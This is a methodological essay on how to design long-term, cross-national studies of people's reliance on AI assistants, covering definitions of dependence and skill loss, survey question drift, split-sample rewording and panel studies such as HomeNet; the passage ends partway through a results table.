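# Designing long-term, cross-national studies of human reliance on AI assistants

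## What is to be measured, and over what comparison

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many people now ask these programs questions they once took to a doctor, a teacher or a search engine, or worked out for themselves. Long-term, cross-national studies of reliance on AI assistants are meant to show whether years of this habit lead people in different countries to need the assistant for knowledge and judgement, lose skills, or change how much they trust it. This research has only begun. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed the 37 studies of problematic AI use they found in a July 2025 search. Most were one-off questionnaires, 17 came from China, and 20 sampled college or university students.

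One reason to measure reliance over years is the concern that human influence could decline slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and a loss of influence in one system speeds the loss in the others. This could happen without a sudden takeover or hardship, and even while people grow richer. A survey of individuals could not confirm this thesis by itself. But if the thesis is right, no single event will mark the change, and researchers who start measuring only once it is obvious will have no baseline.

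### Five things people call dependence

Suppose Ana puts every medical question to an AI assistant, such as what a rash is, what a blood test means, or whether two medicines can be taken together. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, describes uses that include diagnosing oneself and interpreting lab results. Whether Ana is dependent on the assistant depends on which of five things we mean by "dependent".

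*Reliance* is acting on an AI system's output, and it is a behaviour. Ana reads that her painkiller clashes with her blood-pressure tablets, and she stops taking it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the usual measures to experiments in which a "judge" takes advice from an "advisor". The switch fraction is how often people drop their own first answer for the advisor's. The weight of advice, for questions with a numerical answer, is

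weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If Ana would have waited two days with a fever before seeing a doctor, the assistant suggests four, and she settles on three, the weight is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. A researcher can't tell from either measure whether she was right to move. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision one should have kept. They distinguish it from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement. The two can occur separately, since a person may overrely only once, or be overdependent for years without having accepted a wrong answer.

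*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will do what Ana needs when its errors could hurt her. A standard definition, quoted in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), includes uncertainty and vulnerability, so idle trivia questions hardly involve trust. Reliance can rise while trust stays the same. If Ana loses her health insurance, for example, she might act on the assistant's answers far more often without thinking any better of them. KFF found that most people who asked chatbots about health wanted quick advice, and that the cost of care and trouble getting it also played a part, particularly for younger adults. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes polls in which use of AI for health grew while Americans stayed sceptical of AI companies, though doubting a company is not quite the same as doubting its assistant's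 answers. Trust and reliance are not fully independent, however. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. Perhaps people come to trust what they have to use, and a study needs to measure both trust and reliance to find out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews that how much people rely on a system does not show how far it deserves trust.

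*Epistemic dependence* is needing AI to form or check beliefs that one could not readily form or check another way. It reflects a person's alternatives as much as the person. While Ana can ring a nurse, she may consult the assistant ten times a day and hardly depend on it. If the only clinic in town closes, her dependence rises immediately, even though she asks no more than before. Better answers do not remove this dependence. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin the idea that a person who merely receives a correct conclusion has not exercised judgement, because the system has replaced it. Everybody depends on doctors in the same way, so dependence is not a harm in itself. It causes harm when the source is wrong or unavailable and nobody within reach can make up for it.

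*Problematic use* is use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of their life. If Ana lies awake asking an assistant about the same mole for the fortieth time, her use is problematic even if she never acts on the answers.

*Skill atrophy* is the loss of an ability a person once had, and the evidence for it is how well the person performs without AI. Ana could once tell from her son's breathing whether an asthma attack needed the hospital. After five years of asking an AI assistant, she may no longer be able to. This could happen even if she trusts the assistant only moderately and feels no compulsion to use it. It might not happen if she uses the assistant for lab results, which she could never read, and still judges his breathing herself.

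Asking Ana whether she has lost her skill is a poor substitute for testing it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that someone who gives up a task knows she is out of practice, whereas a surgeon who keeps operating successfully with an AI's help has no such cue. In a related area, Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three comparisons of people's self-rated knowledge of AI with their test scores and found a correlation of .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). All three comparisons came from one research programme and concerned knowledge of AI rather than asthma, so the result justifies some caution about self-ratings but not much more.

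In ordinary talk, people mix the five together. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) explained AI dependence by habit, efficiency and delegation, but also mentioned a feeling of fading ability and some distress when the chatbot was unavailable. Researchers are not much more careful with the terms. Dagnino and colleagues found "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" used as synonyms in work that was really about compulsive use, handing over thinking, or emotional attachment. A headline that AI dependence has risen could therefore mean almost any of the changes in Ana's life above.

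### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Ana's daughter is fifteen and has had an assistant since she was twelve. She never learned to judge her brother's breathing, so she has no such ability to lose. Writers on medical training call Ana's case deskilling and her daughter's never-skilling. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which an AI's errors become part of how a person reasons.

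Evidence of skill loss from automation predates chatbots. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying with heavy automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. Their cognitive skills had declined more. They lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and were slow to recognise and deal with failed instruments. *AI as Teammate* (2026) finds no direct evidence yet of never-skilling among clinical trainees. It suggests that such evidence may be slow to appear because assessments designed for people who already have a skill do not register its absence as a decline.

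The two cases need different comparisons. The daughter's score will probably rise from one yearly test to the next as she learns. But if she goes from 40 points at fifteen to 55 at eighteen, and eighteen-year-olds ten years earlier averaged 70, she is 15 points behind them despite improving every year. Only a comparison with people of the same age who grew up without the assistant, in an earlier year or in a place with less use, would show that gap. For Ana, a before-and-after test is mostly sufficient, though she is also getting older, and some of her decline might have happened without the assistant.

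Whether this matters depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing mental arithmetic to calculators is a small loss, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They think language models are different because the models are not reliably correct and because the abilities at stake, such as critical reasoning, are ones people need for judging everything else. The first reason weakens as models improve, and Macnamara and colleagues accept that a skill may become unnecessary where AI is close to perfect. Ibrahim and colleagues respond that a better system's remaining errors are harder to spot. The second reason does not depend on the error rate, and it is the stronger reason to test general judgement as well as particular skills.

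### Why a single sitting is too short

Most experiments on reliance last one session. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of these with an assistant that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Ana mostly gets no such feedback, since most rashes clear up whatever she does about them. The experiment therefore gives good grounds for thinking that people's reliance on an assistant doesn't always depend on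 how reliable it is, but with only five conversations per person, it cannot show how five hundred would change the way Ana reasons.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) discusses reliance that would leave a person's own capacity to reason intact. Researchers usually measure task accuracy, reliance rate and trust calibration (how well trust matches the system's real accuracy) straight after a session. Some studies have followed people for longer, including one of logistics professionals whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time. De Jong observes that even these studies measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, not whether they could still manage without it. People can do one without the other. In one experiment that de Jong cites, a language model improved people's performance but left them overconfident about their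 own accuracy. In another, access to a model did not improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them.

Rejecting a wrong suggestion takes judgement, so fading judgement ought to show up as growing overreliance, but only if the system errs often enough to test people. A clinician whose assistant is wrong once in several hundred cases could lose a good deal of diagnostic skill before her reliance figures changed. De Jong offers questions and no new data, so the argument shows a gap in the evidence but leaves open whether skills are eroding.

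Ibrahim and colleagues criticise the measures themselves. A switch fraction requires a single moment of acceptance or refusal and a single known right answer. Ana goes back and forth with the assistant for ten turns, keeps half of what she reads, and lets its first framing influence her next question. Many of her questions, such as whether to have an optional operation, have no known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much a person adopts over the whole conversation, observing whether she checks sources, and judging reliance by its outcome. By the outcome measure, she overrelied if she relied on the assistant and did not get what she needed, and underrelied if she did without it and failed where relying on it would have worked. This suits real use better, but a person who gets what she needs from an assistant every time for ten years counts as relying appropriately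 throughout, even if her own ability has declined. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* calls good assisted work with little learning "autopilot performance". Greengrass proposes that clinicians take periodic tests with the AI switched off.

Even a month of follow-up can show changes in reliance that a single session cannot. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, conversations with an AI lowered belief in false stories but did not lastingly improve participants' ability to spot them. Fourteen participants, about a fifth, moved from checking for themselves towards letting the AI do it. One said at the end that they had been "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking. These fourteen people's own descriptions are weak evidence of a trend.

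### Three designs

In a *single survey*, researchers question one sample once. They can estimate how many Spaniards ask an assistant about their health, and compare young people with old. If young people rely on assistants more, researchers cannot tell whether people outgrow the habit with age or whether this generation will keep it.

In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers ask a new sample the same questions in each round. This shows how a country changes, but not how individuals do. If 30% rely on assistants in both rounds, they may or may not be the same people. An increase is also ambiguous, because new users raise the national average even if existing users rely on assistants no more than before. NORC, for example, found that AI use for health grew most among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. The questions also have to stay the same between rounds. KFF's 32% in March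 was for use in the past year, while the 29% that KFF (2026) reported in June was for use at least monthly, so a reader comparing the two might mistake a change in the question for a decline in use.

In a *panel*, researchers question or test the same people in successive rounds, called waves. This is the only design that lets them see how Ana herself changes. Panels cost more, people drop out of them, and answering the same questions repeatedly may alter the answers. Researchers also can't establish causes from a panel alone, since between two waves Ana may have aged, moved house or switched to a better assistant. A panel that starts with adults will miss never-skilling unless the researchers keep adding new teenagers.

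### Three quantities

A cross-national study can measure any of three quantities, and collecting one while discussing another causes much confusion. Let *Y* be a person's score on one construct, say reliance. The *level* in a country is the average of *Y* at one wave. The *change within persons* is the average of *Y* at the second wave minus the average at the first, over the same people. The *difference between countries in that change* is one country's average change minus another's. A single survey yields the level. A repeated cross-section yields the change in the level, which equals the average change within persons only if the population has stayed the same. Measuring change within persons requires a panel, and comparing that change between countries requires comparable panels in at least two countries.

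In the invented figures below, *Y* is how many of every 100 health questions a person settles using only an assistant's answer. The same people take part in both waves, which are three years apart.

| Country | Level, first wave | Level, second wave | Change within persons | Change compared with country A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 64 | +2 | – |
| B | 41 | 52 | +11 | +9 |
| C | 18 | 37 | +19 | +17 |

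Country A has the highest level at both waves and the smallest change. A health ministry that saw only the second wave would worry about A and not about C, where habits are changing nearly ten times as fast. But the small change in A isn't necessarily reassuring, because its people may have done most of their changing before the first wave. This is a good argument for starting early. An average change of +2 could also combine large changes in opposite directions, such as half the panel going up by 12 and the other half going down by 8.

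Measuring change rather than level also helps when comparing countries, because a constant reporting bias cancels out. Suppose people in country A like to please interviewers and overstate their reliance by 10 points in every wave. The measured level is 10 points too high, which can distort any ranking based on it, but the measured change is still correct. If the wish to please weakens between waves, the change is wrong too. For example, if the overstatement falls from 10 points to 4, a true rise of 8 points is measured as a rise of 2.

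## Repeated surveys in many countries, and questions whose meaning changes

Most of what researchers know about how countries differ in using and trusting AI comes from surveys that question each person only once. Three of these surveys cover more than thirty countries each. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth in a series of surveys of public trust in AI, run by university researchers with help from the accounting firm KPMG. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey on whether people would hand socially important roles, such as doctor or teacher, to AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, a face-to-face survey of workers.

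| Study | Fieldwork | Who took part | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025, online | 48,340 adults in 47 countries | 66% intentionally use AI at least every few months; 46% are willing to trust it |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | July and August 2023, online | 30,994 internet users in 35 countries | 76% would accept AI as a companion, 61% as a mental-health advisor, 50% as a child's teacher, 45% as a doctor |
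| Henseke | Mostly the first half of 2024, face to face | About 36,600 workers in 35 countries | 12% use generative AI at work |

Countries differ widely in their use of AI and their willingness to rely on it. Intentional use ranges from 43% in the Netherlands to 92% in India and Nigeria. Use of generative AI at work ranges from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Willingness to accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor ranges from 26% to 71%. Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for gender, loneliness, anxiety, optimism, life satisfaction and trust in online information, and still found a gap of almost 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries.

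Some of these differences probably reflect who answered the surveys. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to each population by age, gender and region, but not by education. University graduates made up 87% of their Indian sample and 82% of their Egyptian sample, against 31% of their German sample. They also find that graduates use and trust AI more. So when they report that 57% of people in emerging economies are willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones, they are partly comparing samples with different shares of graduates.

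Only a few of the questions come close to measuring dependence. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over three quarters of the 2,499 students had felt unable to complete their work without AI. A student who felt this way once, just before a deadline, could truthfully say yes, so the figure is weak evidence of what students can do unaided.

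### Why one survey's figure cannot continue another's

In late 2024, Gillespie and colleagues found that 50% of German employees and 57% of French employees used AI at work at least occasionally. In Henseke's data from a few months earlier, no country in Europe was much above 25%. Use was growing, but surely not fast enough to explain the gap. Online samples tend to include more people who are comfortable with technology, and the two surveys also asked different questions. The European interviewers asked workers whether they used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Henseke points out that a worker could say yes because of an older decision-support system, that nobody can report AI they don't notice, and that workers who say yes may use AI every hour or may have tried it only once.

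Surveys that word the question differently get different totals. Henseke calculates from Eurostat's 2025 household survey that roughly 15% of working-age Europeans used generative AI for work, and cites a telephone survey in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the past year. The pattern across countries and industries seems more robust than the total. Where more workers reported using AI, more firms did too, with a correlation of 0.86.

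British figures vary even more. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report that 92.7% of 2,002 adults surveyed in December 2025 had used an AI chatbot at least once. They cite two other British surveys, which found 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 89% of their respondents rated their own digital skills as good or very good. The three figures therefore don't show that use more than doubled and then fell sharply. To measure a trend, researchers have to repeat the same survey in the same way.

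### What fresh samples show, and what they hide

Gillespie and colleagues can do this for 17 countries, which they surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again two years later. They do not appear to have published a later wave yet.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
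| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

Willingness to rely on AI, which measures trust rather than actual reliance, fell in 12 of the 17 countries. In Japan it fell from 43% to 21%, while in South Korea the average score did not change. Trust fell while use rose, which is good evidence that neither is a reliable proxy for the other.

Because each wave surveyed different people, however, the figures don't show who changed. People who had used AI for years may have grown disappointed, or sceptics may have started using it because their employers told them to, and a study of dependence needs to distinguish between the two.

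Frequent surveys also catch changes that widely spaced ones miss. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports results from a yearly US survey conducted with Bentley University. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Researchers who had surveyed only in 2023 and 2026 would have reported almost no change. Those who had surveyed only in 2025 and 2026 would have reported a sharp turn against AI, and missed that it mostly reversed an earlier improvement in opinion.

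When each survey draws a new sample, arithmetic can sometimes reveal a little about whether individuals changed their minds. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who see more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. In those three years, about a quarter of the age group was replaced as people turned 30 and teenagers turned 18. If nobody who stayed in the group had changed their mind, and those who left thought much like the rest, 98% of the newcomers would have to see more harm than good to bring the total to 47%. That is not believable, so unless the samples were badly off, many young people did change their minds. The calculation doesn't show which ones, or whether they also use AI less.

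More survey series may become useful with time. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives a baseline for awareness, concern and excitement in 25 countries. The market-research company Ipsos has published a multi-country AI Monitor since 2022. In *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, Carmichael (2025) reports its finding that 53% of people say AI products and services have changed their lives in the past three to five years. The period this question covers depends on when it is asked. Someone answering in 2025 looks back to about 2021, but someone answering the same question in 2030 will look back to about 2026 and leave out the arrival of ChatGPT.

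### How "using the internet" changed its meaning

The Ipsos question is a mild case of *question drift*, in which a question comes to mean something different to respondents while its wording stays the same. Researchers who tracked the early internet faced this problem for two decades and mostly dealt with it by rewriting their questions.

*Survey Questions* (Perrin and Duggan, 2015) describes how the Pew Research Center defined an American internet user. Until January 2005, interviewers asked people whether they ever went online, either for email or to reach the "Internet or World Wide Web". That wording suited a time when people dialled in from a computer. The next version used two questions to cover anyone who used the internet or email "at least occasionally". In April 2012 Pew added a third question, about getting online with a phone, tablet or other mobile device, and a year later it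 merged the first two. Since a yes to any of the questions was enough, the 2012 addition could only raise the count. If the count rose that spring, some of the added users may already have been online before the question changed.

Pew Research Center's questions about online news went out of date in the same way. *Lessons learned from more than 20 years* reports that in 1996 interviewers asked about "computer on-line sources". After the 2006 elections, Pew offered three named types of news site and an "other" option, and as many people chose "other" as chose any of the three. Once smartphones arrived, the staff were unsure whether people who read news in an app think of that as being online.

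The European Social Survey, which questions people in many countries every two years, had a further problem with wording that differed between languages. FORS's *European Social Survey in Switzerland* (2019) preserves the Swiss questionnaires. In 2002 the German version asked how often people used the internet, the World Wide Web or email for private purposes. In 2004 the German version no longer included the words "World Wide Web", but the French version still did. This tiny difference may not have changed anyone's answer, but it arose within one country and one round.

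The European Social Survey's organisers cut its question on internet use after the fifth round to shorten the interview. They reworded it for the eighth round because they judged that internet use had become too common for the old question to fully capture the digital divide. The new question, listed in the survey's *Item usage report 2003 2021* (2023), mentions computers, tablets and smartphones. Because the two versions never ran in the same round, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference between the two series comes from growth in internet use and how much from the change in wording.

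This problem persists even with a mature technology such as the internet. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why survey estimates of the number of Americans online don’t always agree*, estimates of the share of Americans online in 2017 and 2018 ranged from 79% to 89%. One of the federal surveys asks whether anyone in the household has internet access, which doesn't show whether a particular member uses it.

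### "Do you use AI?"

The meaning of questions about AI is changing faster. Suppose that in the first wave Ana opens a chatbot every day and says yes when asked whether she uses AI. Three years later, she reads the AI summary at the top of her search results, her phone drafts her messages, and her office software condenses her email. She now says no because she hasn't opened a chatbot for months, although more of what she believes comes from AI than before. Her neighbour, whose habits haven't changed, switches from no to yes because he has read that spam filters use AI.

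Some evidence suggests that people's idea of AI is this unreliable. Gillespie and colleagues asked about social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants, and 36% of people did not know that these rely on AI. For social media the figure was 47%, although 90% of people use it. In the 17 countries with two waves, the share who did not know this about social media barely changed, from 44% to 46%, despite two years of headlines about AI.

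Gillespie and colleagues asked only about *intentional* use and told respondents to leave out AI that works behind the scenes, as in email filters and search engines. This exclusion made sense when search engines only ranked pages, but Enock and Margetts observe that people now often meet AI-written summaries in search without having looked for them. Researchers who keep the exclusion get a nominally comparable trend but miss a growing part of what people take from AI, while those who change it can no longer compare new results with old ones.

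Self-ratings can drift as well. In South Korea, people's average rating of their own knowledge of AI fell from 3.1 to 2.7 on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024, while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 51% to 67%. The ratings probably fell because people had found out how much there was to know about AI, not because they knew less after two years of ChatGPT.

The question about companions in Yankouskaya and colleagues' study may be the next to change in meaning. Respondents said whether they would use an "AI generated companion to support me in day-to-day tasks". The researchers interpret the answers as being about companionship, but "day-to-day tasks" sounds more like a secretary's work, which may partly explain why companion came so far ahead of doctor. Since 2023, both simulated friends and assistants that carry out errands have become familiar products. If the question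 is repeated, the answers could change greatly merely because people now picture a different one of these products.

### When the assistant itself changes

Even if people understood a question the same way in every wave, they would be judging a different product. People who answered questions about AI in late 2022, before ChatGPT was released, did not have it in mind. In the later wave, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general. Of those asked about healthcare, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 44% of those asked about generative AI. This 8-point gap, due only to the subject people were assigned, is nearly as large as the 9-point fall in willingness to rely on AI over two years.

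Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the fall came from experience, as people used AI more and learned its limits. That is plausible, but the figures fit equally well if people's opinion of the old systems stayed the same and they thought less of the new ones. We can't tell which explanation is right from surveys that ask a new sample each time about "AI systems".

Opinions can also stay nearly the same while the technology changes. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI gives worse medical advice than people do. The share who said so fell by five percentage points, while the models improved enormously. This suggests a small gain in trust, but trust may well have fallen relative to what the systems could do.

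Suppose Ana acts on 50 unchecked answers a year in both waves, and the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 2% between them. Her reliance is the same, but she now acts on one wrong answer a year instead of five. The same behaviour can therefore be excessive in the first wave and not in the second because a company updated its model. A researcher who recorded only "uses an AI assistant" could not detect this change.

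### Asking about acts, and recording the product

Surveys can partly avoid this problem by asking what people did, without using the word "AI". Enock and Margetts first described chatbots and gave examples, then asked how often people used them for each of five purposes. Among those who used them at least weekly, 64% very often used them for practical tasks, such as writing text or looking up facts, and 31% used them for personal and emotional support. A change in one of these figures would be much easier to interpret than a change in "use".

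For measuring dependence, starting from the person's need is probably even better. An interviewer can ask Ana to think of the last time she had a question about her health, what she did first, and whether she checked the answer anywhere else. People will still have health questions in ten years, even if the products have changed. The list of possible answers will need updating, and Pew's experience in 2006 suggests that when more people answer "other", the list is out of date. People can't report AI they never notice, however a question is worded, so researchers need records of actual use to measure it.

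Researchers also have to record which assistant people are talking about. Most users probably could not name the model, but they can usually name the product and say whether they pay for it. Researchers can then look up which model the company was supplying that month. At every wave, they could also ask the most popular assistants the same few hundred questions and score the answers to get an error rate to compare with the reliance figures.

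Saved answers would also help separate changes in people from changes in the assistant. People in each wave would read the same stored replies and say which ones they would act on. If willingness to act on them rose, that would mean people had changed, or at least their idea of what an AI answer is worth. This test covers only stated intentions and a few old replies, so it would supplement the questions about behaviour.

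In *cognitive interviews*, researchers ask people how they understood a question and how they arrived at their answer. A cheaper version puts written follow-up questions, called probes, into an online survey. GESIS, a German social-science institute, did this for part of an EU survey on the use of information technology. It probed 15 questions with 145 German and British workers and concluded that several wordings, answer options or German translations needed improvement. Researchers usually do this testing once, before the first wave. Drift in meaning is a reason to repeat it before every wave and in every language, above all for questions whose wording has not changed.

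### Splitting the sample when a question has to change

Eventually a question becomes so dated that researchers must replace it. They can still keep the trend if they randomly give half the sample the old question and half the new one in the wave where the wording changes. Pew did this in early 2005 with its question about what people do online, giving each wording to half of a sample of 2,201 adults (Pew Research Center, *Questions and Methodology*, 2005).

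Suppose that in wave 1, 40% of people say yes to "Do you use AI?". In wave 2, a random half gets the same question, and 48% say yes. The other half gets a new question that mentions search summaries and writing tools, and 60% say yes. Then

- real change = 48 − 40 = 8 points
- effect of the new wording = 60 − 48 = 12 points
- apparent change without the split = 60 − 40 = 20 points.

Without the old question in wave 2, researchers would have announced a rise two and a half times the real one. They also need to report the two halves of the split separately. In the example, combining them would give 54% and an apparent rise of 14 points, 6 of which come from the wording. Pew's published figures from its 2005 survey combined both forms.

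Splitting the second wave between two wordings makes the estimated change less precise. With 2,000 people in each wave, and so 1,000 for each wording in the second, the estimate of 8 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The margin grows to more than 5 points when researchers compare that change with the change in another country. Researchers also need to split the sample in every country and language, because mentioning search summaries may add 12 points in one place and 2 in another, depending on which products people use there.

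Gillespie and colleagues report that the share of employees whose organisation uses AI rose from 34% in 2022 to 71% in 2024, but the answer options changed between the two surveys. In 2022 employees could answer yes, no or don't know. In 2024 they rated the extent of use on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted anything above "not at all" as a yes, which they disclose in a note. An employee who would have answered "don't know" in 2022 might well have chosen "to a small extent" in 2024. AI use in organisations certainly grew, but some of the reported increase may be due to the new answer options.

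A split sample corrects for a change in a question's wording, but not for a change in how respondents understand the old wording. The 8-point rise is a real change in use only if the old question meant the same thing in both waves. Suppose probes show that 5 of the 48 points come from people who were thinking only of search summaries, which did not exist in wave 1. In the original sense of the question, use has then risen by 3 points. The researchers can work this out only if they also know what respondents had in mind in wave 1, and they can't go back and ask. Researchers starting a study now should therefore ask some of their first respondents to describe, in their own words, what they count as using AI, and keep the answers.

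## Panels that return to the same people

Repeated surveys of new samples can't show which people changed, so researchers have to return to the same people to find out. A Carnegie Mellon University team did this in the 1990s, when few American homes were online. Their study, HomeNet, ran long enough for them to find that most of their first conclusions no longer held.

### HomeNet

According to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center, a research team gave computers and free internet accounts to 256 people in 93 families, starting in 1995. Software on the server recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they exchanged and how many websites they visited. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their social lives and moods before they started and again in May 1997.

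In *Internet Paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) reported on 169 of these people after their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families and had smaller social circles, and their loneliness, stress and depressive symptoms increased. The researchers called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate, and communication usually does people good. The study made the front page of the New York Times, under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", although the effects were small. The average participant's nearby social circle shrank from 24 people to 23, according to an account published by ABC-CLIO.

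The team questioned the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compares the two sets of results.

| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months | With more internet use, over 2–3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Communication with family | Fell | No overall effect |
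| Stress | Rose | Rose |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |

The right-hand column covers 208 people because the team included anyone who had completed two of the three surveys, so the two columns describe slightly different groups. This difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the early rise in depressive symptoms and the later fall both appear in the larger group.

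The team also started a second panel, of people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. Kiesler and colleagues count 446 participants, while the journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, gives 406. Participants answered questionnaires three times between February 1998 and February 1999. This time, people who used the internet more gained friends nearby (a regression coefficient of 0.12) and further away (0.15), spent more time face to face with family and friends (0.09), and had more positive feelings (0.14). They also became slightly more stressed (0.01), less keen to stay in Pittsburgh (−0.13), and less knowledgeable about the city when tested (−0.03). The coefficients probably don't share a scale, because the 0.01 for stress was statistically significant while a 0.03 for community involvement was not. They therefore show the direction of each effect more reliably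 than its size.

These averages also hid opposite changes. Outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier.

### Why the harm faded

Kiesler and colleagues mainly credit changes in the internet. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled, so participants were much more likely to find their friends and relatives online. Instant messaging and far more news and health information also became available. Kraut told Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that the internet was "a better place to be" than in 1995.

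But the participants had also become experienced users after two or three years, and Kiesler and colleagues accept that following one group can't separate the effects of growing experience from those of a changing internet. They favour the changing internet as the explanation because their second panel, questioned at about the same time as the follow-up, also showed mostly good effects. This is weak evidence at best, because the first panel contained more computer novices. If going online mainly harms novices, the second panel would have done better even on the internet of 1995.

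A third possibility is that the first families were unusual. They already had strong social ties, and few of the people they knew were online, so time on the internet could easily take them away from those relationships. People who adopt a technology early often use it under conditions that later adopters never face.

To separate these explanations, the team would have needed a group of complete novices who started using the internet in 1998. If they had also become lonelier in their first year, the likely explanation would be inexperience; otherwise, it would be the improvement in the internet. Researchers studying AI can plan for this comparison from the start by enrolling a new group of first-time users at every wave and following them alongside the earlier groups.

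The team tried to run an experiment within the second panel. They offered free internet service to a random half of the households that had bought computers, and paid the other half $225 instead. Six months later, 94% of the households offered free service were online, but so were 84% of those paid, and the team gave up the comparison. AI assistants are often free to use, so people in a comparison group would probably start using them even sooner.

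HomeNet doesn't justify assuming that early harm from AI will fade, though it is sometimes told as a comforting story in which people worry about a technology and then adapt. Early benefits could fade too, and a skill that people lose slowly might show no decline in the first year.

### What panels of AI users have found

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran one of the most closely spaced panels on AI so far. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* covers six waves, two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. The panel began with 1,007 Americans and had 434 in its last wave. The team chose the United States because Apple was about to build AI into its devices there, which would expose many people to it at once (Henestrosa, 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*). Because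 the team recruited nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, and mostly people who already used AI, the panel can show how habits develop but not much about how they begin.

The most important finding about reliance is available only second-hand. *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary by WRKdefined, describes a six-wave study of over 1,000 Americans across ten months, which matches the Tübingen design. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. WRKdefined interprets this as people learning what AI is good for. That is plausible, but the summary gives no figures, so the size of the decline is unknown.

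Results from a smaller American panel seem to point in the opposite direction. For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 adults in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. Between the first two waves, the participants took part in an experiment in which some used AI as usual and others talked to it daily about social and emotional matters.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
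|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

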